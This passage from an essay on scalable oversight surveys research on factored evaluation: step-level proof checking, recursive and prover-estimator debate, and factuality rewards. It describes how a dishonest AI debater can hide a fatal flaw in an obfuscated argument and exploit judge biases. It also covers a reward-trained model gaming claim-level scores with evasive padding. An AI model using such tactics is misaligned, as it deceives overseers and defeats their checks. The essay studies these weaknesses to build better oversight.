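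"Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning" tests whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. When a mistake was inserted into ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the model changed its final answer only 9.6% of the time, which suggests that it often ignored what it had written. With factored decomposition, where the model answers each subquestion in a separate context, it changed its answer 33.6% of the time. Most of this gain came from the question-and-answer format, since the model changed its answer 28.7% of the time even when it answered the subquestions in a single context.

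Separate contexts made a bigger difference when the user suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy then fell by 21.3 percentage points with ordinary reasoning and 29.1 points with subquestions in one context, but by only 9.2 points with separate contexts. A model that answered a subquestion without seeing the user's suggestion could not adjust its answer to fit the suggestion.

When there was no misleading suggestion, factored decomposition was less accurate than ordinary reasoning. It answered 81.8% of questions correctly, compared with 86.0% for ordinary reasoning and 79.7% when the model saw worked examples but did not reason. Some subquestions made no sense without the original question, and the model sometimes repeated subquestions that it could not answer. These results come from a single 2023 model, but the trade-off resembles the one in Ought's experiment, because isolation removed context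 that the model needed as well as misleading context.

### Grading proofs whole or in steps

Informal mathematical proofs are a more demanding test than film reviews. Unlike a formal proof in Lean, an informal proof leaves out many assumptions and routine steps, so the judge has to work out what each step depends on.

In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of grading 429 proofs of competition problems. Human experts had marked the proofs out of seven, and the researchers counted a proof as correct if its mark was at least six. GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available model from OpenAI, either judged the whole proof at once or divided it into steps and judged each in a separate call, with that step highlighted. In the step-by-step version, a proof passed only if every step passed.

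The table also includes a whole-proof prompt with stricter instructions, which the researchers tested on the same proofs. F1 combines precision and recall.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, usual prompt | 73.6 | 78.5 | 76.0 |
| Separate call for each step | 89.4 | 36.4 | 51.7 |
| Whole proof, strict prompt | 95.0 | 26.2 | 41.0 |

The usual whole-proof verdicts were correct 89.1% of the time, compared with 85.1% for the step-by-step verdicts. These figures imply that about 22% of the proofs were correct. The whole-proof judge therefore accepted roughly 8% of the flawed proofs and the step-by-step judge roughly 1%, but the step-by-step judge also rejected nearly two thirds of the correct ones. One would expect this pattern from the weakest-link rule, which Mahdavi and colleagues suggest is the likely cause.

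The strict prompt produced a similar trade-off without separate calls. It required full justification for every step and a written log of the checks in one response. So a supervisor who only wants to accept fewer flawed proofs may not need to split proofs into steps. Some rejections may also come from a mismatch in standards, because a proof marked six out of seven can contain a small gap that a strict judge of single steps would count as an error.

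Mahdavi and colleagues note, however, that *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reported an improvement from step-by-step judging. Its method gives the judge of each step the problem and the whole solution, but the judge has to base its verdict on what the solution has established up to that point. This is a looser kind of factored evaluation than Ought's, because the judge concentrates on one step but can still see the others.

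*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. Its method first checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof as soon as any check finds an error. With three rounds, this takes at most seven checks. The early checks usually catch obvious errors, so only the proofs that pass them are checked more closely.

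They tested it on 1,000 graded solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), with GPT-5-mini as the judge. A single check of the whole proof accepted 92% of the correct proofs and caught about 66% of the flawed ones (calculated from the reported balanced score). The combined method accepted 85% of the correct proofs and caught 82% of the flawed ones. This is a much better trade-off than the one in Mahdavi and colleagues' experiment.

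Some of this gain could come from checking more often. To test that, Huang and colleagues also repeated the whole-proof check several times and rejected the proof if any check found an error. The combined method did better with the same amount of computation. They then used both methods to help Gemini 3 Pro write and revise proofs for the six problems of the 2025 IMO. The model scored 13 points out of 42 without checking, 17 with repeated whole-proof checks and 22 with the combined method, which also used about a quarter fewer tokens than the repeated checks. Four of the combined method's five extra points came from one problem, so the olympiad result alone is weak evidence. Together with the larger tests, however, it suggests that checking parts of a proof finds errors that repeated checks of the whole proof miss.

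### Research-level proofs

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, used a harder test set of 21 AI-written proofs from the FirstProof challenge. Experts had established that 11 were valid and 10 were flawed. A method got credit for rejecting a flawed proof only if it also identified a step that was actually wrong. The table gives averages over three runs.

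| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs rejected (of 10) | Correct in total (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, GPT-5.4 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16.0 |
| Whole proof, Codex 5.4 | 7.3 | 8.0 | 15.3 |
| One sentence at a time, Codex 5.4 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| Steps with written dependencies, Codex 5.4 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 18.0 |

The last method is Sun's own. For each step with conclusion $a_i$, the AI agent lists the statements it uses from the proof, $\Gamma_i$, the results it brings in from elsewhere, $\Sigma_i$, and the routine background rules, $\mathcal{T}_i$. The step is valid if

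$$\Gamma_i\cup\Sigma_i\vdash_{\mathcal{T}_i}a_i,$$

which means that the conclusion follows from those statements by those rules. In effect, the agent writes out the interface of every step. It must support each outside result with a proof or a precise source, and it may call a step flawed only if it can state a specific error and confirm it on a second look. It accepts the proof only when it has verified every step.

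Writing out the dependencies caught one more flawed proof than reading sentence by sentence, but it also rejected one more valid proof. All three valid proofs that the agent rejected relied on unstated conventions. One concerned a subgroup of a real semisimple Lie group. Specialists assume that such a subgroup is linear, meaning that its elements can be represented by matrices. The agent worked only from the general definition, which does not guarantee this, and rejected the proof rather than add the assumption. It accepted the proof once Sun supplied the problem's initial conditions and a reference solution.

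This resembles the case of the high-school activists, where the judge also lacked a fact from outside the step. But here the missing fact was not in the proof at all, so showing the agent more of the text would not have helped. The agent needed knowledge that the author and the intended readers already had.

The experiment is too small to establish which method is best, since the results differ by only two or three proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro also classified all 21 correctly when Sun asked it to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps in each whole proof. Sun plausibly suspects that the model had learned from public discussion of the challenge. If it had, the other models may have benefited too, although Sun discarded runs that showed direct exposure. Otherwise, a good prompt and a capable judge were enough for this set without splitting the proofs.

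### Errors that come from splitting, and errors between the parts

A splitter can hide an error by tidying up the argument. Suppose a proof shows that 2 solves an equation and concludes that it is the only solution. If the splitter records the conclusion as "2 is a solution", the step becomes valid and the mistake disappears. To prevent this, *FaithSieve* (2026) tells the splitter to keep words such as "only", "all" and "unique", to preserve the assumptions of each case, and not to correct mathematical errors. It also checks for splits that make an inference seem better justified than it was in the original. The fact-checkers described earlier also changed the meaning of some claims, but in a proof, losing a single word can make an invalid step pass.

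Even when an argument is split faithfully, checking each part separately can miss errors that don't belong to any single part. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system in which many AI agents work on long mathematical proofs and review the sections separately. Even if each section looks plausible, one may use an earlier result under the wrong assumptions, a definition may shift between sections, or the proof may omit a case. The proof may also establish something other than what the original problem required. The system therefore has reviewers read the complete proof as a single argument, with the section reviews available for reference. One concrete fatal error is enough to reject the proof, however many reviewers approve it.

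Careful interfaces between sections could catch some of these errors. If each section states its assumptions precisely, a judge can compare them with what the earlier sections proved. A forgotten case is harder to catch because no section covers it, so someone has to check, as a separate step, whether the listed cases include every possibility.

### Finding the actual flaw

Most of these tests count a rejection as correct whenever the argument is flawed, even if the judge objected to something harmless. This can happen often under the weakest-link rule. A judge who misses the one bad step in a 20-step argument, but wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, would still reject the argument 62% of the time. That judge would look fairly good at detecting flaws without having found any, and wouldn't help someone trying to repair the argument.

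*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure this. It contains five groups of long solutions, in which experts confirmed the correct ones and identified the errors in the flawed ones. Four groups cover medical exam questions, graduate-level science, applications of mathematical theorems, and programming. In the fifth, which covers law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, experts labeled individual sentences, including 2,282 about surgery that the researchers considered reliable.

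Language models had to decide whether a solution was flawed and say what was wrong with it. A model could do well at the first task and poorly at the second. On the science questions, for example, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at recognising flawed solutions, but worse at identifying the first error. The best model on that dataset identified the error in 69% of the flawed solutions. When OpenAI's o3 could compare the flawed solution with a correct one, it agreed with the experts on the first error in 79% of cases, so the models were missing some errors they could find with more help.

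The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. The programming data include explanations that correctly call code wrong but misidentify the bug. The best model found the fault in 40% of these explanations, and human experts in only 26%. The low human score suggests some labels are debatable. But these are also the cases where knowing the answer is most likely to mislead a judge who sees the whole argument. A judge who sees only one step could be less affected, although Recchia and colleagues did not test this.

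Their datasets don't include a comparison of step-by-step and whole-solution judging, and the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. Another language model decided whether each description of an error matched the expert's, which adds some uncertainty to the scores. With the same labels, researchers could now test whether a step-by-step judge rejects an argument at the step that contains the error. Sun's experiment required this but included only ten flawed proofs.

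### Would better judges and larger trees solve the problem?

A proponent of factored evaluation could reply that Ought used inexperienced people and tiny trees, and that Mahdavi and colleagues used a mediocre judge. More reliable judges would reject fewer sound arguments under the weakest-link rule, and larger trees would make each step easier to judge.

Good evidence supports the part about judges. Huang and colleagues examined proofs that the dataset listed as correct but their combined method had rejected. They sorted the judge's objections into critical errors that the human graders had missed, minor errors, and nonsense.

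| Judge | Critical errors | Minor errors | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |

Nearly all of the weakest judge's objections were nonsense, while most of the stronger judges' objections pointed to something real. So with a good judge, the method is less harsh on correct proofs than its scores suggest. However, the researchers were assessing their own method and looked at only 10 to 20 cases per model.

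A strong judge can still miss errors in a weaker model's arguments. Mahdavi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to grade 48 flawed proofs that a weaker model had written for two difficult problems from the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad, and it accepted seven. Neither taking the majority of five verdicts nor providing a correct solution fixed this. GPT-5 was reading whole proofs, so step-by-step checks might have caught some of these errors, and newer models may do better.

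Judges are also limited by the text they are shown. Even the best possible judge would find the claim about high-school activists plausible from the two quotes, because the quotes don't include the facts that refute it. In Sun's experiment, the agent needed to know a convention before it could accept a valid proof. A more knowledgeable judge might have known the convention, but no judge could work out from general knowledge what an unseen part of a film review says.

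The reply also requires a judge strong enough to assess every step reliably, but factored evaluation is meant for supervisors who are weaker than the system they oversee. In the table above, the weak judge's objections were almost worthless. A judge strong enough to be reliable on every step may also be able to assess the whole argument, as Gemini 3.1 Pro may have done with Sun's proofs. Splitting is most valuable when a judge is reliable on single steps but loses track of the whole argument. Among the experiments on proofs, Huang and colleagues' results with GPT-5-mini are the clearest example of this.

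Larger trees have less evidence behind them. Ought hoped that a depth-5 tree would reliably settle a wider range of claims than a depth-2 tree, but its data did not show that depth 2 was better than depth 1. More layers can make each step simpler and give critics room to make and support objections, but they also give judges more chances to reject a sound argument.

More layers also don't guarantee that anyone will ask the right question. A larger tree could have a branch for the activists' ages or for a forgotten case in a proof, but somebody has to notice that the branch is needed. The more successful systems rely on a reader of the whole argument to do this. Huang and colleagues begin with the complete proof before examining its parts, and *Stellar Colosseum* ends with a review of the assembled argument. Supervisors who can't read the whole themselves would have to rely on an AI system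 to read it and honestly report the weak points. Those weak points would also have to be findable, and an author who wants a false conclusion accepted has every reason to hide them.

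## When the author of an answer chooses how it is divided

In fact-checking, the evaluator runs the splitter, so the author of a text has no direct say in how it is divided. Recursive debate leaves the splitting to the AI system under evaluation, because that system may be the only one that understands its answer well enough to divide it. A dishonest system can use this freedom to split an easy question into parts that nobody can check. The experts in Ought's 2020 experiment had the same freedom, but only over small trees of quotes from a single film review.

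### Recursive debate and its weak point

In a recursive debate, one AI system answers a question and supports the answer with several subclaims. A second system picks the subclaim it considers false. The first system supports that subclaim with smaller ones, and they continue until the dispute is small enough for a human judge to settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large software change. The second system says that one function returns a wrong value. The dispute narrows to a call to a software library, and then to which version of the library the company runs, which the judge can look up without reading the code.

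The judge follows only one path through the tree. With 20 subclaims at each of five levels, the tree ends in 3.2 million small claims, but the judge reads only one of them. This works if the second system can tell at every level which subclaim is false. The 2018 proposal for debate included a proof that a judge with limited computing power can settle very hard problems this way, but the proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power.

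Real debaters can run into an obfuscated argument, where both sides know there is a flaw but neither can find it with reasonable effort. Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime and splits the argument into 20 subclaims, each that the number has no factor in a certain interval. If the intervals divide the range from 2 to the number's square root, exactly one subclaim is false.

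The honest debater also knows that one of the intervals contains a false claim, but has to guess which one. If the dishonest debater divides each chosen interval into 20 smaller ones, for five levels in total, random guessing reaches a false claim on average once in 3.2 million debates. In the rest, the judge sees a true claim and the dishonest debater wins. The trick relies on the weakest-link rule, under which a single false subclaim defeats the conclusion, so the dishonest debater has only one to hide.

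### Debates between people

Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that people ran into the same problem when they debated physics questions. The judges had passed a short test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easier physics question wrong, so they couldn't work out the answers themselves. Barnes and her colleagues had already changed the rules to stop several other tricks. For example, a debater might use an ambiguous word and settle on a convenient meaning later. The new rules let the opponent ask what the word meant, and the debater's teammate, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, had to answer.

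Dishonest debaters could still build long arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to find. As far as the researchers could tell, this was possible for every physics question they studied. The honest debater could only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a correct argument. In both cases the judge saw a complicated argument in which almost every step anyone checked was right.

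Barnes's report also describes a recipe that works in formal logic for any false claim $F$. The dishonest debater picks a statement $A$ that has about a 50% chance of being true and that neither side can check, then makes two subclaims:

$$A\qquad\text{and}\qquad A\Rightarrow F.$$

If $A$ is false, so is the first subclaim. If $A$ is true, the second is false, because it is an implication from a true statement to a false one. So exactly one is false, and nobody knows which. The debater can defend either subclaim in the same way, using a new statement $B$. For instance, $B\Rightarrow A$ and $(B\Rightarrow A)\Rightarrow A$ together imply $A$. After ten rounds there are 1,024 subclaims, only one of which is false.

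A judge might become suspicious of an argument about $F$ that depends on an unrelated statement. The factoring argument also looks odd next to an ordinary proof that the primality test works. The physics arguments had no such obvious warning sign, but the researchers did not systematically show them to other experts, who might have found the errors. The debates therefore show that competent people can get stuck in this way, but not how often an AI system would.

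One way to avoid this problem is to have the debaters write out the entire argument in steps that a human could judge. A 2024 protocol does this, but it loses the main advantage of recursive debate, which is that nobody has to write or read most of the argument tree.

### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the recursion but change the second system's task. The prover answers the question and divides its answer into parts. The second system, the estimator, only estimates the probability that each part is true. The prover then chooses which part to pursue, whereas in the older debates the opponent chose.

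In the July 2026 version of the rules, $q$ is the number of parts in each division, $d$ is the number of times the debaters divide a claim, and $r$ is a fixed number below 1.

1. The prover answers yes or no. The estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and the prover earns $r^{d+1}$ if it matches the prover's answer.
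2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability $p$ for the current claim is too low, about right or too high. Write this as $s=1$, $0$ or $-1$.
3. The prover divides the claim into $q$ subclaims, whose answers determine the answer to the claim.
4. The estimator assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. A random draw from these probabilities gives a full set of verdicts, which together imply a verdict $v$ on the claim, either 1 or 0. The prover earns $r^k s(v-p)$, where $k$ counts down from $d$ to 1.
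5. The prover picks a subclaim. The estimator's probability for it becomes the new $p$, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. After $d$ divisions, a human judge decides the remaining claim, and the prover earns $s(v-p)$ with the judge's verdict as $v$.

The estimator loses whatever reward the prover gains. In the last step, the prover must produce the underlying evidence without seeing the rest of the debate, so it can't adjust the evidence to fit the path the debate took.

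The reward in step 4 tests consistency. An estimator that gives a claim a 90% chance of being true, then gives its parts probabilities that imply 40%, has contradicted itself. The prover earns a reward if it predicted the direction of the change.

In the factoring example, the estimator runs the fast test and says that the number has no chance of being prime. When the prover lists 20 intervals, the estimator says that exactly one contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one. This implies that the number isn't prime, so the estimator is consistent and the prover earns nothing. The prover then pursues an interval for which the estimator has said there is a 95% chance of no factor. If the prover says that 95% is too low, it wins 0.05 in 19 cases out of 20 and loses 0.95 in the other:

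$$0.95\times0.05-0.05\times0.95=0.$$

If the prover doesn't know where the factor is, it gains nothing on average by saying "too high" either. The estimator only had to spread its uncertainty in a way that such a prover couldn't improve on, and it could do that without finding the factor.

### What the main theorem guarantees

The theorem has two parts. Let $L(x)$ be the correct answer to question $x$, $A(x)$ the prover's answer and $V$ the prover's total reward. The stability constant $\rho$ measures how easily small doubts about the parts of an answer can overturn the whole answer, and the protocol sets $r=1/\rho$.

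The first part says that honesty pays. Suppose that for all but a share $\gamma$ of questions, the prover knows the right answer to every subclaim that could come up, and that for all but a share $\gamma$ its way of dividing the question has a stability constant of at most $\rho$. Then there is an honest prover that can expect

$$\mathbb{E}[V]\ge\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}$$

on at least a share $1-2\gamma$ of the questions, however powerful the estimator is.

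The second part limits what a dishonest prover can earn. For every prover, there is an estimator that holds its average reward to

$$\mathbb{E}[V]\le\frac{\Pr[A(x)=L(x)]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta.$$

A prover who answers 70% of questions correctly can therefore expect at most 70% of the honest prover's guaranteed reward, plus a small amount $\eta$. The estimator needs computation of order $q\,2^{3q}nd^2/\eta^2$, where $n$ is the length of the question, and may query the prover's strategy at every step.

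The second part holds even if the prover's divisions are unstable and nobody can check the subclaims, but the first part needs stability. If the prover knows the right answer but can only support it with an unstable argument, it may lose, and the supervisor will then miss a correct answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments when both are unstable.

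Both parts concern average rewards, so the winner of a particular debate may still be wrong. The theorem also shows only that a good estimator exists. The proof builds one by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has in practice. Anyone using the protocol has to hope that ordinary training will find a similar estimator.

### Stability, and a text with 20 parts

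Let $z$ be the list of correct verdicts on the parts and $M$ the rule that turns verdicts on parts into a verdict on the whole. Suppose somebody's beliefs give a random list $z'$ in which each part has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. The division is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon$ and all such beliefs,

$$\Pr[M(z')\ne M(z)]\le\rho\,\varepsilon.$$

The stability constant is the smallest $\rho$ for which this holds. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. A sceptic has to reject a quarter of the favourable studies to overturn the claim. If the sceptic picks that quarter at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of rejection and the majority is certain to disappear, so the constant is 4.

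The table applies the same definition to the two combination rules that matter most for a 20-part text. Its figures are new calculations, not taken from the paper. If $m$ claims are supported and the text needs at least $t$, the constant is $m/(m-t+1)$, because overturning the verdict takes $m-t+1$ errors and a sceptic can spread them evenly over the $m$ claims.

| Statement about the whole text | Errors needed to overturn it | Stability constant | Guaranteed reward with one division |
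|---|---|---|---|
| At least 16 of 20 claims are supported, when all 20 are | 5 of 20 | 4 | 1/16 |
| At least 16 of 20 claims are supported, when 18 are | 3 of 18 | 6 | 1/36 |
| At least 16 of 20 claims are supported, when 16 are | 1 of 16 | 16 | 1/256 |
| All 20 steps hold | 1 of 20 | 20 | 1/400 |

A statement about how much of a text is correct is stable if it holds by a wide margin. An argument that needs every step to be correct has no margin, and the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 11 times smaller than for the text with 18 supported claims.

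The text with 18 supported claims, for which $r=1/6$, shows where the guarantee comes from. An honest prover asserts that at least 16 are supported. If the estimator agrees with certainty, the prover earns $1/36\approx0.028$ at the start and nothing afterwards. If the estimator instead puts the chance at only 10%, the prover's expected reward at the start falls to 0.003, but the prover then objects that the estimate is too low. If the estimator is accurate when it judges the 20 claims, the prover earns $0.9/6=0.15$ for the inconsistency. If the estimator stays consistent with its low estimate, it has to be wrong by at least 0.15 about one of the claims, and the prover picks that claim and earns 0.15 from the human judge.

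When an argument needs all 20 of its steps, the estimator can do more damage with smaller errors. It might give the conclusion a 50% chance, then say that exactly one step is bad and that each step is equally likely to be bad. By that account the conclusion is certain to fail, although the estimator is wrong by only 0.05 about each step. If $r$ were still $1/6$, the honest prover who had called 50% too low would lose 0.083 and win back only 0.05 from the judge. Setting $r=1/20$ cuts that loss to 0.025 but also reduces the guaranteed reward to 1/400.

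Dividing a text into 20 parts at once is impractical anyway, because the computation the estimator needs includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is 64 for two parts and about $10^{18}$ for 20. The factor appears because the estimator has to give a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, and 20 subclaims have more than a million combinations.

The prover could instead divide an argument in half repeatedly. Each division then has a constant of 2, and five levels cover 32 steps with a guaranteed reward of $1/2^6=1/64$. But for an argument of $N$ steps, the guarantee is $1/(2N)$, or one in two million for a million steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of $\rho^d$ debates to get a useful signal. For an argument that needs every step, that is about as many debates as there are steps, so the supervisor saves little work by not checking them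 all. The protocol takes much less work than a full check only when $\rho$ is far below $q$.

### The error in the first version

The first version of the paper, from June 2025, had a mistake in its main theorem. That version defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of a subclaim given the truth of other subclaims. The July 2026 revision uses the overall probability of each subclaim. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who had not worked on the first version, found the mistake, fixed it and joined as authors.

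The choice of measure can matter a lot, as with the estimator who thinks that exactly one of the 20 steps in a correct argument is bad. Overall, it gives each step a 5% chance of being bad, which is off by only 5 percentage points. But if the first 19 steps are good, it must conclude that the last one is bad, so its conditional probability for that step is off by 100 percentage points. Beliefs like these let an estimator undermine a correct argument.

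### How many good arguments are stable?

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post that introduced the first version, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. They borrow John von Neumann's method of correcting errors by majority vote. But somebody would have to know that the evidence is independent, and they leave open whether a human judge could tell. Apparent independence can mislead, because language models share mistakes, and nine that look like independent judges can be worth little more than two.

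Barnes praised the technical work in a reply to the post, but didn't think it should change anyone's view much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She said the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her 2020 report. She had always seen the difficulty as telling honest complicated arguments from dishonest ones, and a supervisor can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. She also read the stability condition as excluding any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. Under the revised definition, such an argument still qualifies, but its constant is as large as its number of parts, so her objection would now be about the resources required.

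She sees two reasons for hope. First, obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, perhaps because debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument for what they know. She suspects that the honest debaters in her experiments could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Second, someone might design a protocol that recognizes when the debaters would know where to look for a flaw. For example, mathematicians who understand a primality test can quickly see whether one of its lemmas is wrong, but nobody can look at 20 intervals and see which one contains a factor.

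Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the debaters could write machine-checked proofs in Lean for the mathematical parts of an answer, where the conclusion depends on every step, and use prover-estimator debate for parts that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This fits what is known about each kind of claim, but many arguments fall in between. A legal or strategic argument, for example, may need all ten of its steps to hold even though none is precise enough to write in Lean.

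A commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving answered that the two must be the same model or very similar models, and that the estimator should be able to see the prover's reasoning or context. If the prover is a stronger model, the guarantee fails. Another commenter said people may have consistent biases, such as doubting every claim that sounds negative. A prover could exploit this by steering the debate towards such claims. Irving agreed that systematic human error can break the method before the debate has any effect.

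### The first attempt to train it

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models to act as prover and estimator. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of up to several thousand words. Two copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters played the two roles, and larger commercial models stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch.

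Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover hardly changed from the original model, and its rewards were usually negative or close to zero. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In one debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout even though it could read the passage.

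Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not just a result of model size, because rewards that favour honesty in theory may give a model too weak a signal to learn from. They could be right, especially as the proof relies on an estimator that nobody knows how to build. But their experiment can't distinguish this from the simpler explanation that the models were too small to divide a claim sensibly. They name small models and limited computing power among the likely causes. They also trained the estimator to match the judge's verdicts instead of using the protocol's own rewards, and kept the trees shallow.

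Guan and Hou don't regard their result as a refutation of the theory, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. They published in June 2026, a month before the corrected theorem, so nobody appears to have tested the revised protocol yet.

Stronger models can do well in simpler debates. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that in code, logic and mathematics, a judge above a certain level of ability did better after hearing a debate than after hearing a single adviser. In one pairing, Claude Opus 4.6 debated and Opus 4.5 judged. This suggests that a new test of prover-estimator debate should start with much more capable models than a 1-billion-parameter Llama.

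### Training a model against claim-level scores

A model can also learn to exploit a division it doesn't choose, because it still decides which claims to make. When developers use a factuality score as a reward in training, the model becomes more likely to write the kinds of answers that score well, whether or not the developers wanted them.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using VeriScore's verdicts in the reward. When asked in early experiments who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that few details about his work were available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. A judge who checks each claim separately would find almost nothing wrong with this answer.

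The full reward in their experiments was

$$\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the original model's answer}],$$

where $T$ is the number of claims and $F$ the number with support. The first term rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third comes from a model that compares two whole answers to the question. By setting $\lambda$ or $\mu$ to zero, Chen and colleagues could see what each term contributed. GPT-4o then judged how often the trained model's answers were better than the original's, with 50% meaning no change.

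| Reward | Supported claims (%) | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and whole-answer comparison | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

A claim-by-claim evaluator would rate the answers in the second and third rows as clear improvements, because they contain more true claims and a larger share of their claims are true. But GPT-4o preferred the original answers. Chen and colleagues found that the model had added general facts that were true but less relevant to the question. The whole-answer comparison corrected most of this problem and lowered precision by less than two points.

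The experiment has no human ratings, and VeriScore provided both the reward and the final score, though with a different model for each. Some of the gain in precision could therefore come from writing in a way that suits VeriScore. The loss of relevance is less likely to be an artifact of VeriScore, because a different judge detected it.

Padding an answer with trivial true claims can also raise such a score. This is one reason *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a fact checklist prepared in advance with a penalty for long or redundant answers.

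Another option is not to split the answer at all. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* compares a VeriScore reward with its own all-or-nothing reward, which checks the undivided answer for contradictions. With Qwen3-8B, 45.8% of claims in long answers were false after training with the all-or-nothing reward, compared with 51.7% after training with VeriScore. The all-or-nothing reward therefore did better even on a measure that counts errors claim by claim. The model's score on a general helpfulness test fell by 1.4% with the all-or-nothing reward and 22.8% with VeriScore.

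The comparison doesn't show that splitting caused the harm, because the two rewards also differ in whether a partly correct answer earns anything. A model can raise its score under partial credit by adding safe claims around a false one, whereas under the all-or-nothing reward any false claim reduces the score to zero. The all-or-nothing reward would also give an empty answer full marks, so the researchers rely on a penalty for moving too far from the original model to prevent empty answers.

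A later comparison by another group found almost no difference between the two rewards. *Only Say What You Know* reports VeriScore's combined measure of precision and detail, averaged over five sets of questions:

| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | All-or-nothing reward | Learning from filtered answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
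| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

Both rewards helped Llama considerably and did little or nothing for the two smaller Qwen models. These figures leave out general helpfulness, where the earlier experiment found the largest gap, so they don't contradict that finding.

The last column shows the paper's own method, which uses claim-level scores without turning them into a reward. VeriScore rates each step of a model's reasoning, and GPT-5 removes or tones down whatever in the answer came from unreliable steps. The model is then trained to imitate the labeled reasoning and the filtered answers. Because these examples are fixed, the model can't learn by trial and error which answers VeriScore overrates. This is probably safer than using a reward, but VeriScore's mistakes still end up in the examples, and VeriScore also produced the scores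 in the table.

Chen and colleagues needed a judge that could read a whole answer and tell whether it addressed the question. For a question like the one about Leon Wildes, an 8-billion-parameter model was good enough. Someone supervising a system on work they don't understand may have no such judge.

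## Plans and research outputs

The quality of a plan or research paper depends heavily on how its parts fit together. A plan can be impossible to carry out even if each step is sensible, and a study can fail to answer its question even if every number in the paper is accurate. Researchers now grade both plans and papers item by item, which gives some evidence on how far factored evaluation extends beyond checking facts.

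### Five reasonable steps that make a bad plan

Suppose a school district has $50,000 to find out whether it should buy a reading programme. An AI system proposes these steps, in this order:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| 1. Recruit 40 schools and pay each $500 for taking part. | $20,000 |
| 2. Train the teachers at 20 of the schools to use the programme. | $15,000 |
| 3. Thank all 40 schools with a workshop on the programme's methods. | $8,000 |
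| 4. Test the pupils' reading at the end of term. | $12,000 |
| 5. Compare how much pupils in the two groups of schools have improved since the start of term. | $3,000 |

A judge who sees one step at a time could approve all five, since each is normal in such a study and none costs too much by itself. But together they cost $58,000. Step 3 also teaches the programme's methods to the 20 comparison schools before the test, which removes the contrast that step 2 created. And step 5 needs reading scores from the start of term, which no step collects.

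The plan has two less obvious gaps. It doesn't include asking parents for permission to test their children. Also, a test at the end of term won't show whether pupils keep their gains, which matters if the district will be paying for the programme for years.

A richer interface would reveal the overspending, the spoiled comparison and the missing scores. Let $s_i$ describe the situation after step $i$, including how much money is left, which schools know the methods and which scores exist. If step $i$ has requirements $P_i$ and effects $E_i$, and the plan has $n$ steps and a goal $G$, the plan works when

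$$s_i=E_i(s_{i-1}),\qquad P_i(s_{i-1})\text{ holds for every }i,\qquad G(s_n)\text{ holds}.$$

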